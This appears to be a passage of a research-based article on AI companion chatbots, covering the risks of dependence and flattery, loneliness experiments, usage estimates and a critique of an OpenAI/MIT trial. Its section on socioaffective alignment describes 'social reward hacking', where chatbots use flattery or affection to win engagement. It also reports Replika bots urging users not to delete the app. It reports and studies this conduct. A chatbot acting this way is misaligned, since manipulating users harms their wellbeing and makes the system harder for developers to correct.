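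One such harm is a "retreat from the real", in which people give up the messy company of others for an assistant that tries to please them. Gabriel and colleagues argued that some people might come to prefer a chatbot because it is always available, adapts to them and does not judge, whereas the prevailing view was that people turned to chatbots because they lacked human company. The opposing view is that talking to a chatbot can make people more sociable by giving them practice or confidence. Researchers had argued over the same question about the internet since the 1990s.

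The best figures in 2024 on whether companion chatbots displace human relationships came from Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. They asked 1,006 students who used Replika how it had affected their human relationships. About 23% said it had stimulated them, about 8% said it had displaced them, and the rest reported neither. These are self-reports, however, and people who are drifting away from their friends may not notice, or may not blame the app.

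Dependence is a different worry, since someone can keep all their friends and still be unable to give up a chatbot. Gabriel and colleagues describe a range of attachment, from one like a child's fondness for a toy to an inability to part with the product. A company could exploit strong attachment to influence what users believe or to collect more of their data. Attachment can also do harm without anyone exploiting it. Some Replika users, for example, felt guilty when they failed to meet the app's supposed needs.

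Gabriel and colleagues accepted that people also depend on one another, often unequally, but thought the imbalance was greater with an assistant because it has no feelings. An assistant that behaves badly doesn't have to face the other person's anger or loss of respect, as a friend would. They recommended that developers test for emotional dependence and never design for it. They also suggested learning from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance. In the survey by Maples and colleagues, one student reported feeling dependent on Replika for their mental health. The researchers saw no clear pattern of harm, but they had not measured dependence.

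Critics also objected to flattery. Gabriel and colleagues quote a Replika user who said, "People come with baggage, attitude, ego. But a robot has no bad updates." The researchers feared that an assistant that always agrees would give users no reason to reconsider their opinions, and that they might come to expect the same agreement from people.

Defenders can answer that people are able to talk to a companion because it doesn't judge them. Several of the students named this as Replika's main attraction, and Gabriel and colleagues grant that a sounding board can help someone think. The argument is a good defence of a chatbot that doesn't scold, but a weaker defence of one that always agrees, because a kind listener can still tell someone they are wrong. Ayrin valued Leo's willingness to tell her she was wrong, and lost interest when that stopped.

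The same openness raises a privacy objection. People who feel close to a chatbot tell it things they would otherwise tell only a partner or a close friend, and the company running it receives what they say. Gabriel and colleagues warned of leaks and blackmail, and of private details resurfacing in a later model's output if the developer trains on the conversations, as OpenAI could by default. On the other side, people may tell a machine about troubles they would hide from everyone else. Maples and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts more readily in anonymous assessments. However, a ChatGPT account is not anonymous to OpenAI. The company could stop training on intimate conversations without making the chatbot a worse companion, but it can't avoid storing them if users want to be remembered.

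Replika's users had already shown in 2023 how much a change to a product can hurt. Gabriel and colleagues argued that developers who let people become dependent on an assistant take on duties of care, somewhat as doctors and therapists do, and should take steps to limit the harm if they have to discontinue it. A defender of companionship could accept these duties, since they concern how companies withdraw products. But Gabriel and colleagues describe the Replika change as a safety measure. A developer that makes its chatbot less warm to prevent dependence will hurt the people who already depend on it, so it has a strong reason to deal with attachment early.

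### The case for companionship

Supporters pointed out that many lonely people have no better option. Maples and colleagues note that two-thirds of people with a known mental disorder never seek professional help, partly because of stigma. Illness and anxiety also keep people at home. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 of 59 Replika users said they had started using the app to combat loneliness, and one user had been alone in a hospital. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, made a similar case on British radio, defending even romantic relationships with the app by citing people with disabilities who need connection.

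The most striking evidence for this argument came from 30 of the 1,006 students in the study by Maples and colleagues, who wrote, without being asked about it, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said that Replika had "almost certainly" been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" at least once.

The researchers had emailed Replika users in late 2021, offering a $20 gift card for a survey that took 40 to 60 minutes. Respondents had to be adult students who had used the app for more than a month. On a standard questionnaire, 90% of them counted as lonely and 43% as severely or very severely lonely, although 90% felt they had medium or high social support. The team sorted the written answers by the benefits they described. Half of the students used Replika as a friend or companion, 18% described something like therapy, and 24% reported positive changes in their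 lives. More than a third reported no benefit.

The 30 accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't show how often Replika prevents suicide. Nobody can know what these students would have done without the app, and the survey had no comparison group of similar students who didn't use it. The survey also missed anyone who quit Replika within a month, some of whom may have quit because it made them feel worse. The results don't apply directly to ChatGPT, because Replika at the time combined a language model with scripts by clinical psychologists and immediately referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. Gabriel and colleagues feared that an assistant that usually responds well to such disclosures might fail someone in a crisis, citing the Belgian man's death in 2023.

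Experiments could get round the lack of a comparison group. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, ran several, and the first compared a chatbot with other ways to spend 15 minutes. Participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Before and after the 15 minutes, they answered the three UCLA loneliness questions on a scale of up to 100 points. The averages were as follows:

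| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did, which is a generous reading of a small experiment. The person was a stranger doing the same paid task, and groups of 46 and 54 people are too small to establish that two effects are equal. The drop in loneliness after YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited for failing a check on the instructions, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when they put these people back in.

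In a longer experiment, 314 people talked for 15 minutes a day for a week to Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4 and stored notes about them, while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during a chat, from 36.6 to 30.7. It fell on each of the seven days, so the effect did not disappear as the novelty wore off.

It is much less clear whether Jessie made anyone less lonely between sessions. The control group also became less lonely, perhaps because people found the daily check-in supportive. Their scores fell by about 1.4 points a day, which over the week adds up to more than the drop in a typical session with Jessie. The researchers compared the control group's scores with those that Jessie's users gave just after talking to it, and even then the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days. The experiment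 is good evidence that chatting with a friendly bot makes people feel less lonely for a while, but weak evidence of a lasting effect.

The experiment most relevant to general-purpose chatbots compared three versions of GPT-4 among 1,381 people. The versions differed mainly in their instructions, but also in their on-screen labels. The companion was caring and friendly. The assistant helped with any topic but used formal, unemotional language, and the third chatbot handled only arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 points with the assistant, and had not changed significantly with the third chatbot.

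The same model relieved loneliness about four times as much when it was instructed to be warm. People who turned ChatGPT into DAN or Leo were making a similar change themselves. Users rated the companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel "heard", and the assistant 25. In the researchers' analysis, feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's competence did. Even the companion's effect was only about 0.3 of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small.

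In a final experiment, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the chat, in case asking beforehand had shaped the answers, and the companion's users were again less lonely. Together, the experiments give the case for companionship firmer support than the case against it had in 2024, but only for effects that appear within minutes. The critics were worried about effects over months and years, which De Freitas and colleagues say remain an open question.

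### Choices that the chatbot helps to shape

Supporters also appealed to freedom. An adult who knows she is talking to software, and enjoys it, seems entitled to continue. Gabriel and colleagues gave this argument considerable weight. They proposed only minimum standards, because reasonable people disagree about what makes a relationship with an assistant good, and they warned against assistants that paternalistically override a user's own view of her interests.

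Gabriel and colleagues also looked at what makes a choice free. In medical ethics, consent is valid only if the person is capable of giving it, is not under someone else's control and has the relevant information. Someone who accepts the terms of service on the first day can hardly know how a year of conversations will affect her. They therefore wanted developers to find ways of renewing consent over time without wearing users out with questions.

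Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) developed this problem further in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what they ought to, and researchers usually treat human goals as fixed and independent of the system. The reward model behind ChatGPT rests on the same assumption. In a long relationship, however, the chatbot influences what the user wants and how she judges its replies. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the user and the system influence each other.

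Kirk and colleagues call the corresponding failure social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In the social version, a chatbot uses flattery or signs of affection to get longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without the developer or the user intending it. Their paper opens with a blogger who had not been looking for love when he fell for a chatbot character, and who wrote, "I never thought I could be so easily emotionally hijacked."

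Attachment can also make a system hard to switch off. Some Replika chatbots urged users not to delete the app, but Kirk and colleagues point out that strong feelings can have the same effect even when a chatbot makes no such request. Users who would grieve for a chatbot will keep it, and may resist its developer's attempts to change it.

Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts that a developer has to settle, knowingly or not. A chatbot can give users what they want now or challenge them for the sake of what they will want later. It can help them make decisions, but its influence may leave them unsure which wishes are their own. It can also meet part of their need for company while making human company harder to bear. Kirk and colleagues present no experiment and no formula for weighing these considerations against each other, and they admit that it is difficult to tell a legitimate change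 of preference from undue influence.

They do suggest asking whether users would endorse the relationship on reflection, once they understood how it was affecting them. This test is hard to apply because the relationship may have shaped the user's answer. A devoted user who says she is happy could be right, or could have come to want only what the chatbot offers. One way to find out is to ask people what they want from their friendships before they start using a chatbot, and again months later. None of the studies available in 2024 had done this, and most research on responses to computers had observed people for a single session.

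## How many people use chatbots for companionship

Published figures for emotional companion use range from under 0.5% of conversations with Claude to 72% of American teenagers. Much of the gap arises because developers count conversations in their own logs, while pollsters count people. Suppose 100 people each have 20 conversations a week with a chatbot, and eight of them each have one of those conversations for company. Companionship would account for 8 of the 2,000 conversations in the logs, or 0.4%, but a survey of the same people would put the figure at 8%.

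Both numbers would be correct. The first shows what people mostly do with the product, and the second shows how many people it could affect as a companion. The rest of the gap exists because researchers define companionship differently. Some count only people who seem unhealthily attached, while others count anyone who has chatted with a bot about their day.

### Emotional cues in ChatGPT's logs

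In August 2024, OpenAI promised to study emotional reliance further. Its first large analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations from late 2024. To protect privacy, no person read them.

Each classifier is a language model given a written question, such as whether the chatbot has used a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie", or whether the user prefers the chatbot to people for emotional discussions. The model labels the text yes, no or unsure, with instructions to disregard any story that the user wants help writing.

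The 25 classifiers form two layers. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence, and the other 20 are narrower. If a broad classifier returns "yes", the software runs the narrower ones linked to it. Otherwise it records a "no" for each of those without running them. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion, but the narrower classifiers can't catch what the broad ones miss.

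For this analysis, the researchers ran a classifier on each conversation as a whole. They also had a version that checked each message separately, which makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages would wrongly flag about 10% of unemotional conversations with 10 messages and 63% of those with 100.

Phang and colleagues compared two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, the spoken version of GPT-4o. Power users had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day, and control users were a random sample of everyone who used the feature. Rates in both groups probably overstate emotional use of ChatGPT as a whole, because in a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers gave a positive result 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text. Speech itself may not be the cause, since a randomized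 trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, which assigned people to voice or text, found no clear gap of this kind. People who want an emotional conversation may instead prefer to use voice.

Power users had higher rates than control users on every classifier, and more than double the rate on some, including the one for pet names. Power users differed even more from one another. On most classifiers, the majority of the roughly 6,000 power users who conversed mostly in English had a positive result in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Rates rose steeply in the top tenth and exceeded 50% for a few people.

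OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written with MIT, concluded that emotional engagement was rare and, even among heavy users, concentrated in a small group. The full paper gives a rate for each classifier but no single percentage for affective use. The summary's figure of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions" seems to refer to the roughly 36 million classifications the software made, several for each conversation.

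The concentration matters because an average over all users would hide the people critics worry about most. The study could also miss some of these people because the researchers ranked users by their voice messages. Ayrin, for instance, mostly typed to Leo.

Power users who had filled in ChatGPT's custom instructions, as Ayrin did to create Leo, showed about the same pattern of emotional cues as those who had not. Presumably most people use the settings for other purposes, such as asking for shorter answers. Phang and colleagues also followed power users who were active on at least 14 days. Emotional cues stayed level or became less frequent for most of these users, but increased for a small group. Researchers can't tell from the logs whether the chatbot caused the increase or something had happened in these people's lives.

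A pop-up survey in November 2024 drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. A minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to do so. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare survey answers with logs. Those who called ChatGPT a friend had emotional cues in more of their conversations, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. But people chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, whereas Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

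### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were affective, that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%, and that romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1%.

The company had Claude sort about 4.5 million randomly chosen conversations from April 2025. It first removed requests for content, such as blog posts and short stories. It then kept conversations in which people sought coaching, counselling, companionship, romantic or sexual role-play, or advice about relationships, which left 131,484, or 2.9% of the sample. Most of these were advice and coaching. The 2.9% would include someone asking how to get on with a difficult colleague, so the much smaller figure is the one for companionship.

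*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists, reported similar figures. It classified 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% as games and role-play. These categories sort messages by topic, so they can miss people who seek company by chatting about other subjects, such as football.

Automated labels are least reliable for rare categories. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that human raters who labelled 100 conversations agreed with Claude on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. That is respectable for such loosely defined categories, but if Claude wrongly labelled just one ordinary conversation in 200 as companionship, those errors alone would make up about 0.5% of all conversations. Claude could also miss some companionship. Anthropic noticed that long counselling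 and coaching conversations sometimes turned into companionship, although the person had come for something else.

We also can't tell from the 2.9% how many people had affective conversations. If 1,000 users have 10 conversations each, 290 of those conversations are affective. They could come from as few as 29 people, if those people have only affective conversations, or as many as 290, if nobody has more than one. The same 2.9% of conversations could therefore involve anywhere from 2.9% to 29% of users. Anthropic's sample contained on average no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category, so a few heavy users did not produce the result. But a random sample includes only some of each person's conversations, and Anthropic cautions that power users may still exist.

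Claude's usage is also a poor guide to how people use other chatbots. Its users are adults who use it mostly for work, and Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic and sexual role-play. Both Anthropic and OpenAI would rather report that few customers are emotionally attached to their products, and outsiders can't check the logs. The two companies have at least published the questions their classifiers use, so other researchers can try the same questions on other conversations.

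### From 0.15% to a million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for users as well as messages. Sam Altman said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The last column below applies OpenAI's percentages to that total.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
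| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

The first figure is 0.15% of 800 million weekly users. Headlines such as TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) come from the same calculation for suicidal planning. If the rate stayed constant, every additional 100 million users would add 150,000 people to each of the first two rows, so 1.5 million people would show signs of heightened attachment if ChatGPT had a billion weekly users.

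Adding the rows together would count some people twice, because one person can show several of these signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI's category of emotional reliance is much narrower than companionship. It covers signs of an exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Someone who enjoys a chat with ChatGPT most evenings and also sees friends should not count. The 0.15% is therefore closer to an estimate of possible emotional dependence, though OpenAI inferred it from what people typed or said rather than from a questionnaire. It also covers a single week, so the number affected over a year would be higher if some people show these signs only during a bad month.

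Rare conditions are hard to count even with a good detector, as OpenAI acknowledged. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) were over-attached, a detector that caught 90% of them would find 1,350. If it also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users, it would add about 1,000 people, making the estimate 0.23%. If it wrongly flagged one in 200, it would add about 5,000, making the estimate 0.63%. This small change in the detector would nearly triple the estimate without any change in users' behavior. OpenAI did not give its detectors' error rates with these estimates, and it warned that the numbers might change significantly as its methods improved. The estimates are best read as orders of magnitude. For heightened attachment, hundreds of thousands of people or a few million would both be plausible.

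### Surveys of adults

Surveys can cover all chatbots at once and don't rely on developers to share data. In spring 2025, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults who were signing up for an experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). A third (33%) had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year. Eight percent did so weekly and 4% daily.

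According to the paper, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used AI designed for companionship. These are shares of the people who reported some companionship use, not of all adults, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the same survey. That works out to about 22% of the whole sample for general-purpose chatbots and under 2%, or some 33 people, for dedicated companions. Although people could name several products, general-purpose chatbots had about 14 times as many of these users as dedicated companion apps.

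Younger people were more likely to report such use. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, which makes them roughly a third lower at 45 than at 25. The odds were about 11 times as high for heavy users of AI as for other people, which is a reason for caution about the 33%. The sample matched the British population by age, gender and ethnicity, but its members belonged to Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for pay, and they were signing up for research that involved talking to an AI. If such people use AI more than the general population does, the survey will overstate how common companionship use is. The institute's own summary slightly overstates the survey result as "over a third of UK citizens".

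The yearly question was also so broad that someone who once asked ChatGPT for comfort after a bad day at work would give the same answer as someone who considers a chatbot their husband. The weekly figure of 8% is a better guide to regular companionship.

American figures are lower. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support and 42% said they used them to search for information, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share among adults under 30 at 20% for emotional support. Pew asked only about emotional support, so people who chat with a bot for fun or company could truthfully answer no. Pew also generally recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, which should bring in fewer AI enthusiasts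 than Prolific does. The gap between 33% and 10% is therefore weak evidence that the British are lonelier or fonder of chatbots than Americans.

Estimates depend as much on who is surveyed as on what they are asked. The Oxford Internet Institute announced another British survey in July, in *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026). Among people who used language models at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, which included help with decisions. That is close to Kirk's 33%, but it excludes people who seldom or never use chatbots, so the share of all adults would be smaller.

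### Surveys of teenagers

Estimates differ most for American teenagers. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, in which 16% had ever used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Far more had used one to find information (57%) or for schoolwork (54%). Courthouse News reports that the sample was 1,458 teenagers and that 64% of them used chatbots, so nearly one in five of those users had sought emotional support or advice from one.

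A few months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) had reported that 72% of teenagers had used "AI companions". Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,060 people of the same ages. It classed 52% as regular users, who used companions at least a few times a month, and found that 13% used them daily.

Teenagers' behaviour can't have changed enough in a few months to explain the difference between the Common Sense Media and Pew results. Common Sense Media gave its respondents a definition of AI companions that named Character.AI and Replika but also included ChatGPT or Claude when people used them "as companions". It excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. In slides by Robb, who co-wrote the report, the first example of what a person can do with a companion is to chat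 about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind". A teenager who had once asked ChatGPT about a favourite band could reasonably answer yes. Pew asked about particular uses by name, which leaves less room for interpretation.

Other answers to the Common Sense Media survey are closer to what most people mean by companionship. In the survey, 33% of teenagers said they used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, while 46% saw them as a tool or program. The 33% is still well above Pew's figures, but it includes practising conversation and role-play as well as emotional support. People who quote the survey's 72% figure as the share of teenagers with an AI friend are misreading it.

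Common Sense Media's newest survey, from March 2026, covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. It found that 86% use AI and nearly a quarter do so every day (Common Sense Media, 2026). Those figures include every kind of use. *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026), an article on the results, reports that 20% of the children who use AI, and 42% of the daily users, find it hard to stay away from it. That resembles one part of emotional dependence, but a child could also find AI hard to give up because it does their homework.

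Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) describes AI as a confidant for some children and holds that AI companionship is unsafe for anyone under 18. A campaigning group has as much reason to notice high numbers as a developer has to notice low ones. But the way the survey recruited children may have lowered its numbers. SSRS, the firm that carried out the survey, reports in *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) that it invited children through their parents, and a child who confides in a chatbot may not say so in a survey that a parent has passed on.

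## The OpenAI and MIT experiment on a month of ChatGPT use

Surveys and logs can show who turns to ChatGPT for company, but not how it affects them. To study that, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had people use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. The companion experiments of 2024 had lasted a week at most. Fang, Liu and colleagues reported the results of the four-week study in March 2025, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

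### Nine groups and four questionnaires

The participants were adults in the United States who agreed to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes and one of three kinds of conversation. This made nine groups, each with about 109 people by the end.

One mode used text, and the other two used ChatGPT's spoken version with different instructions to the model for each voice. The engaging voice was lively and expressive, while the neutral voice was formal and kept an even tone whatever the user's mood. The comparison is relevant to OpenAI's suspicion in August 2024 that a human-like voice would encourage attachment.

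In the open-ended groups, people could talk about anything. The personal groups received a new prompt each day on a subject such as what they were most grateful for, which made the chatbot resemble a companion. The non-personal groups received daily prompts on subjects such as how historical events shaped modern technology, so they used the chatbot more like an ordinary assistant.

Everyone filled in questionnaires on four outcomes:

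| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 questions | 1 to 4 | more loneliness |
| Socializing with people | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 questions | 0 to 5 | more contact with family and friends |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, 9 questions | 1 to 5 | more need for the chatbot |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 questions | 1 to 5 | more trouble controlling use |

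Each score is an average over the questions. The dependence scale was written for relationships between people, and the researchers adapted it to a chatbot.

Four of the 11 authors worked at OpenAI, including Jason Phang, who led the log analysis, but the MIT team ran the experiment, according to MIT Media Lab and OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's stake in the result matters less because the researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome outcome quietly. The findings they published also did not reflect well on heavy use.

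Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished. Losing more than 60% of participants is a problem even in a randomized trial, because randomization makes the groups alike only at the start. If lonely people quit because they found the neutral voice dull, those left in that group would be less lonely on average than the other groups, and the voice would seem to have reduced loneliness even if it had no effect. People who felt worse because of the chatbot may also have been among those who left.

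### Voice, topic and a revised result

On average, the people who finished were slightly less lonely after the four weeks than before, but they socialized slightly less with other people. The March paper also reported differences between the groups, though how long people used the chatbot each day complicated those results.

Both voices seemed better than text at first, with less loneliness and less emotional dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used ChatGPT for longer, especially with the neutral voice. To see what this finding amounts to, it helps to know how the researchers calculated it. They predicted each person's score at the end of the month from the score at the start, the assigned mode and the time spent. With only text and one voice, the equation for loneliness would look like this:

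$$L_{\text{end}} = a + b\,L_{\text{start}} + c\,V + d\,T + e\,(V \times T)$$

- $L_{\text{start}}$ and $L_{\text{end}}$ are a person's loneliness scores before and after.
- $V$ is 1 for someone with the voice and 0 for someone with text.
- $T$ is average daily time, counted in standard deviations above or below the mean, so it is 0 for a person of average use.
- $a$ is a constant, and $b$ is how far the starting score carries over to the final one. For loneliness, $b$ was 0.877, so someone who began a full point lonelier than another participant usually ended almost a full point lonelier too.
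- $c$ is the difference between voice and text at average use.
- $d$ is the difference in loneliness that goes with one more standard deviation of time among people who typed.
- $e$ is how much more, or less, loneliness goes with that extra time among people who talked.

If $c$ were −0.04 and $e$ were 0.02 (invented values), voice users would be 0.04 points less lonely than text users at average use, equally lonely at two standard deviations above average, and lonelier beyond that. The March paper described this kind of pattern as an advantage that diminished at high usage.

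The kind of conversation also seemed to matter. Compared with open-ended chats, personal ones were associated with slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence. Non-personal chats were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. Many critics would have predicted the reverse, since they expected people to get attached by confiding. Someone who asks a chatbot for facts and advice every day may come to feel lost without it, and talking about one's own life may bring loneliness to mind. But the pattern may not reflect a real effect.

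The researchers later revised the paper and removed these effects from its summary. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), they report detecting no significant effects of mode or conversation type on any of the four outcomes at the end of the month. The assignments did change what people and the chatbot said to each other. Text conversations, for example, contained more emotional cues per message than spoken ones, and personal conversations contained more than non-personal ones.

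There were signs of this in the March version. One of its analyses, which followed the same people across the weeks, also found no significant effect of mode or topic. The regressions that did find effects seem to have too many degrees of freedom. One covers 981 people but has 4,896 degrees of freedom, which should be slightly fewer than the number of independent observations. Five rows of data per person would give 4,905 rows, which fits almost exactly. If the calculation treated those rows as separate people, the margins of error would be too small by a factor of up to 2.2 (the square root of five). Small chance differences between groups could then easily have been mistaken for real ones.

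About 327 people finished in each mode, and starting loneliness predicts final loneliness so well that a trial of this size would probably have detected a gap of around a tenth of a standard deviation. Since it found no difference, the engaging voice is unlikely to have a large effect on average loneliness, at least over four weeks of short daily chats. OpenAI's suspicion about voice may still be right for people who choose a voice they like and talk to it for hours.

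### Time spent, which nobody assigned

One result remained after the revision. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month with more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and they socialized less, regardless of mode or topic. This is the result that newspapers reported, but the experiment can't show what caused it.

The researchers randomly assigned only mode and topic, so only differences between those groups could count as effects. They required at least five minutes of use a day but let people decide how much longer to continue. Those who continued for 15 minutes may already have differed from the rest in many ways. The claim that the voice advantage faded has the same weakness, because it rests on comparing people who chose to talk for a long time with people who chose to type for a long time.

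Even if ChatGPT had no effect on loneliness, heavy users could end the month lonelier than light users. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, everyone starts with a loneliness score of 2. Twenty of them then go through a breakup or lose a job. Their loneliness rises to 3, and because they have more on their minds and fewer people to tell, they talk to the chatbot for 10 minutes a day. The other 80 stay at 2 and talk to it for five. At the end of the month, the heavy users are a full point lonelier than the light users, even though both groups started with identical scores. A regression would link five extra minutes a day to an extra point of loneliness, although the extra use was a result of these people's troubles and not a cause of their loneliness.

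Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a published critique of the March version. They find it more plausible that distressed people sought out the chatbot than that five minutes of use a day made people lonely. They give the example of a man they call Jonny, whose total on the eight loneliness questions falls from 32, the highest possible, to 22. He is still lonelier than most participants. They argue that if he also used the chatbot a lot, the analysis would link his heavy use to his high final score and miss his improvement.

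The objection is sound, but Jonny's example doesn't support it, because the regression takes starting loneliness into account. With a carry-over of 0.877, somebody who began at 32, as he did, would be expected to finish at about 30. Jonny finished at 22, so he would count as evidence that heavy use helps. Ophir and colleagues suggest analysing each person's change over the month instead, but this gives exactly the same coefficient for time spent as long as the starting score stays in the equation. A better analysis of the same data can't fully solve the problem. The questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly, so two people with the same starting score may not be equally lonely, and adjusting for that score can't account for later events such as a breakup in week two.

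Personal traits seem to account for much of the link. When Fang and colleagues added participants' traits to the analysis, the figure connecting daily time with loneliness shrank to 0.01. People who tended more strongly to become attached in relationships, and those who saw the chatbot as a friend who could fit into their lives, were more likely to fare badly. In the revised version, trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it were associated with higher dependence and problematic use. These are also correlations, so trust could lead to dependence, or people who already depend on ChatGPT could come to trust it.

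Loneliness and chatbot use may well influence each other. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey that followed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Isolated people later used chatbots more for social purposes, and people who used them more were later more isolated. Knowing the order of these changes makes this better evidence than a single comparison at the end of a month, but here too people chose how much to use chatbots, and something else in their lives could have caused both the use and the isolation.

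To address this, Ophir and colleagues recommend assigning the time as well. Researchers could ask half the participants to talk for five minutes a day and the other half for 30, and compare the groups whether or not everybody complied. If the 30-minute group ended up lonelier, the longer assignment would have caused it. This would be hard to run, since people who have nothing to say to a chatbot won't enjoy talking to it for 30 minutes. Using a chatbot for half an hour because a study requires it also differs from using it that long because you can't stop.

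### No group without ChatGPT

All 981 people used the chatbot, with no comparison group of non-users, so the average fall in loneliness doesn't show that ChatGPT relieved it. Taking part in a study may help a little, as it perhaps did for the control group in the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. People may also sign up when they are feeling low, and feel better a month later for unrelated reasons. The fall in socializing could equally have come from the season or from people tiring of the questionnaire.

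The trial also could not detect a harm common to all nine groups. If every version of ChatGPT left its users 0.2 points lonelier than they would otherwise have been, the differences between the groups would still be zero. The trial therefore provides some evidence about whether one kind of ChatGPT use is worse than another, but none about whether using ChatGPT is worse than not using it.

Ophir and colleagues overlook this when they propose that the main lesson should be the average drop in loneliness, which they find consistent with the long-standing clinical view that being heard helps people. Being heard may help, but the drop is no better evidence of benefit than the figures on heavy use are of harm. Their criticism of the trial's choice of comparison is more persuasive. The regressions compared both personal and non-personal conversations with the open-ended group, whose members could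 talk about either. Comparing personal conversations directly with non-personal ones would have been a cleaner test of whether confiding in a chatbot has effects of its own.

They also grant that the weaknesses they found limit conclusions about safety as well as harm, and that a lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety. Later trials added other comparisons. In one with 296 students, a supportive chatbot did no better at easing loneliness than a one-sentence daily journal, as UBC News reports in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

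### From five minutes a day to 28

Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65. The coefficients in the regression tables are per standard deviation of daily time, not per minute, so multiplying one by the 22-minute gap between the average and the heaviest user would give the wrong result. The paper does not give the standard deviation, but its margins of error imply about 2.7 minutes.

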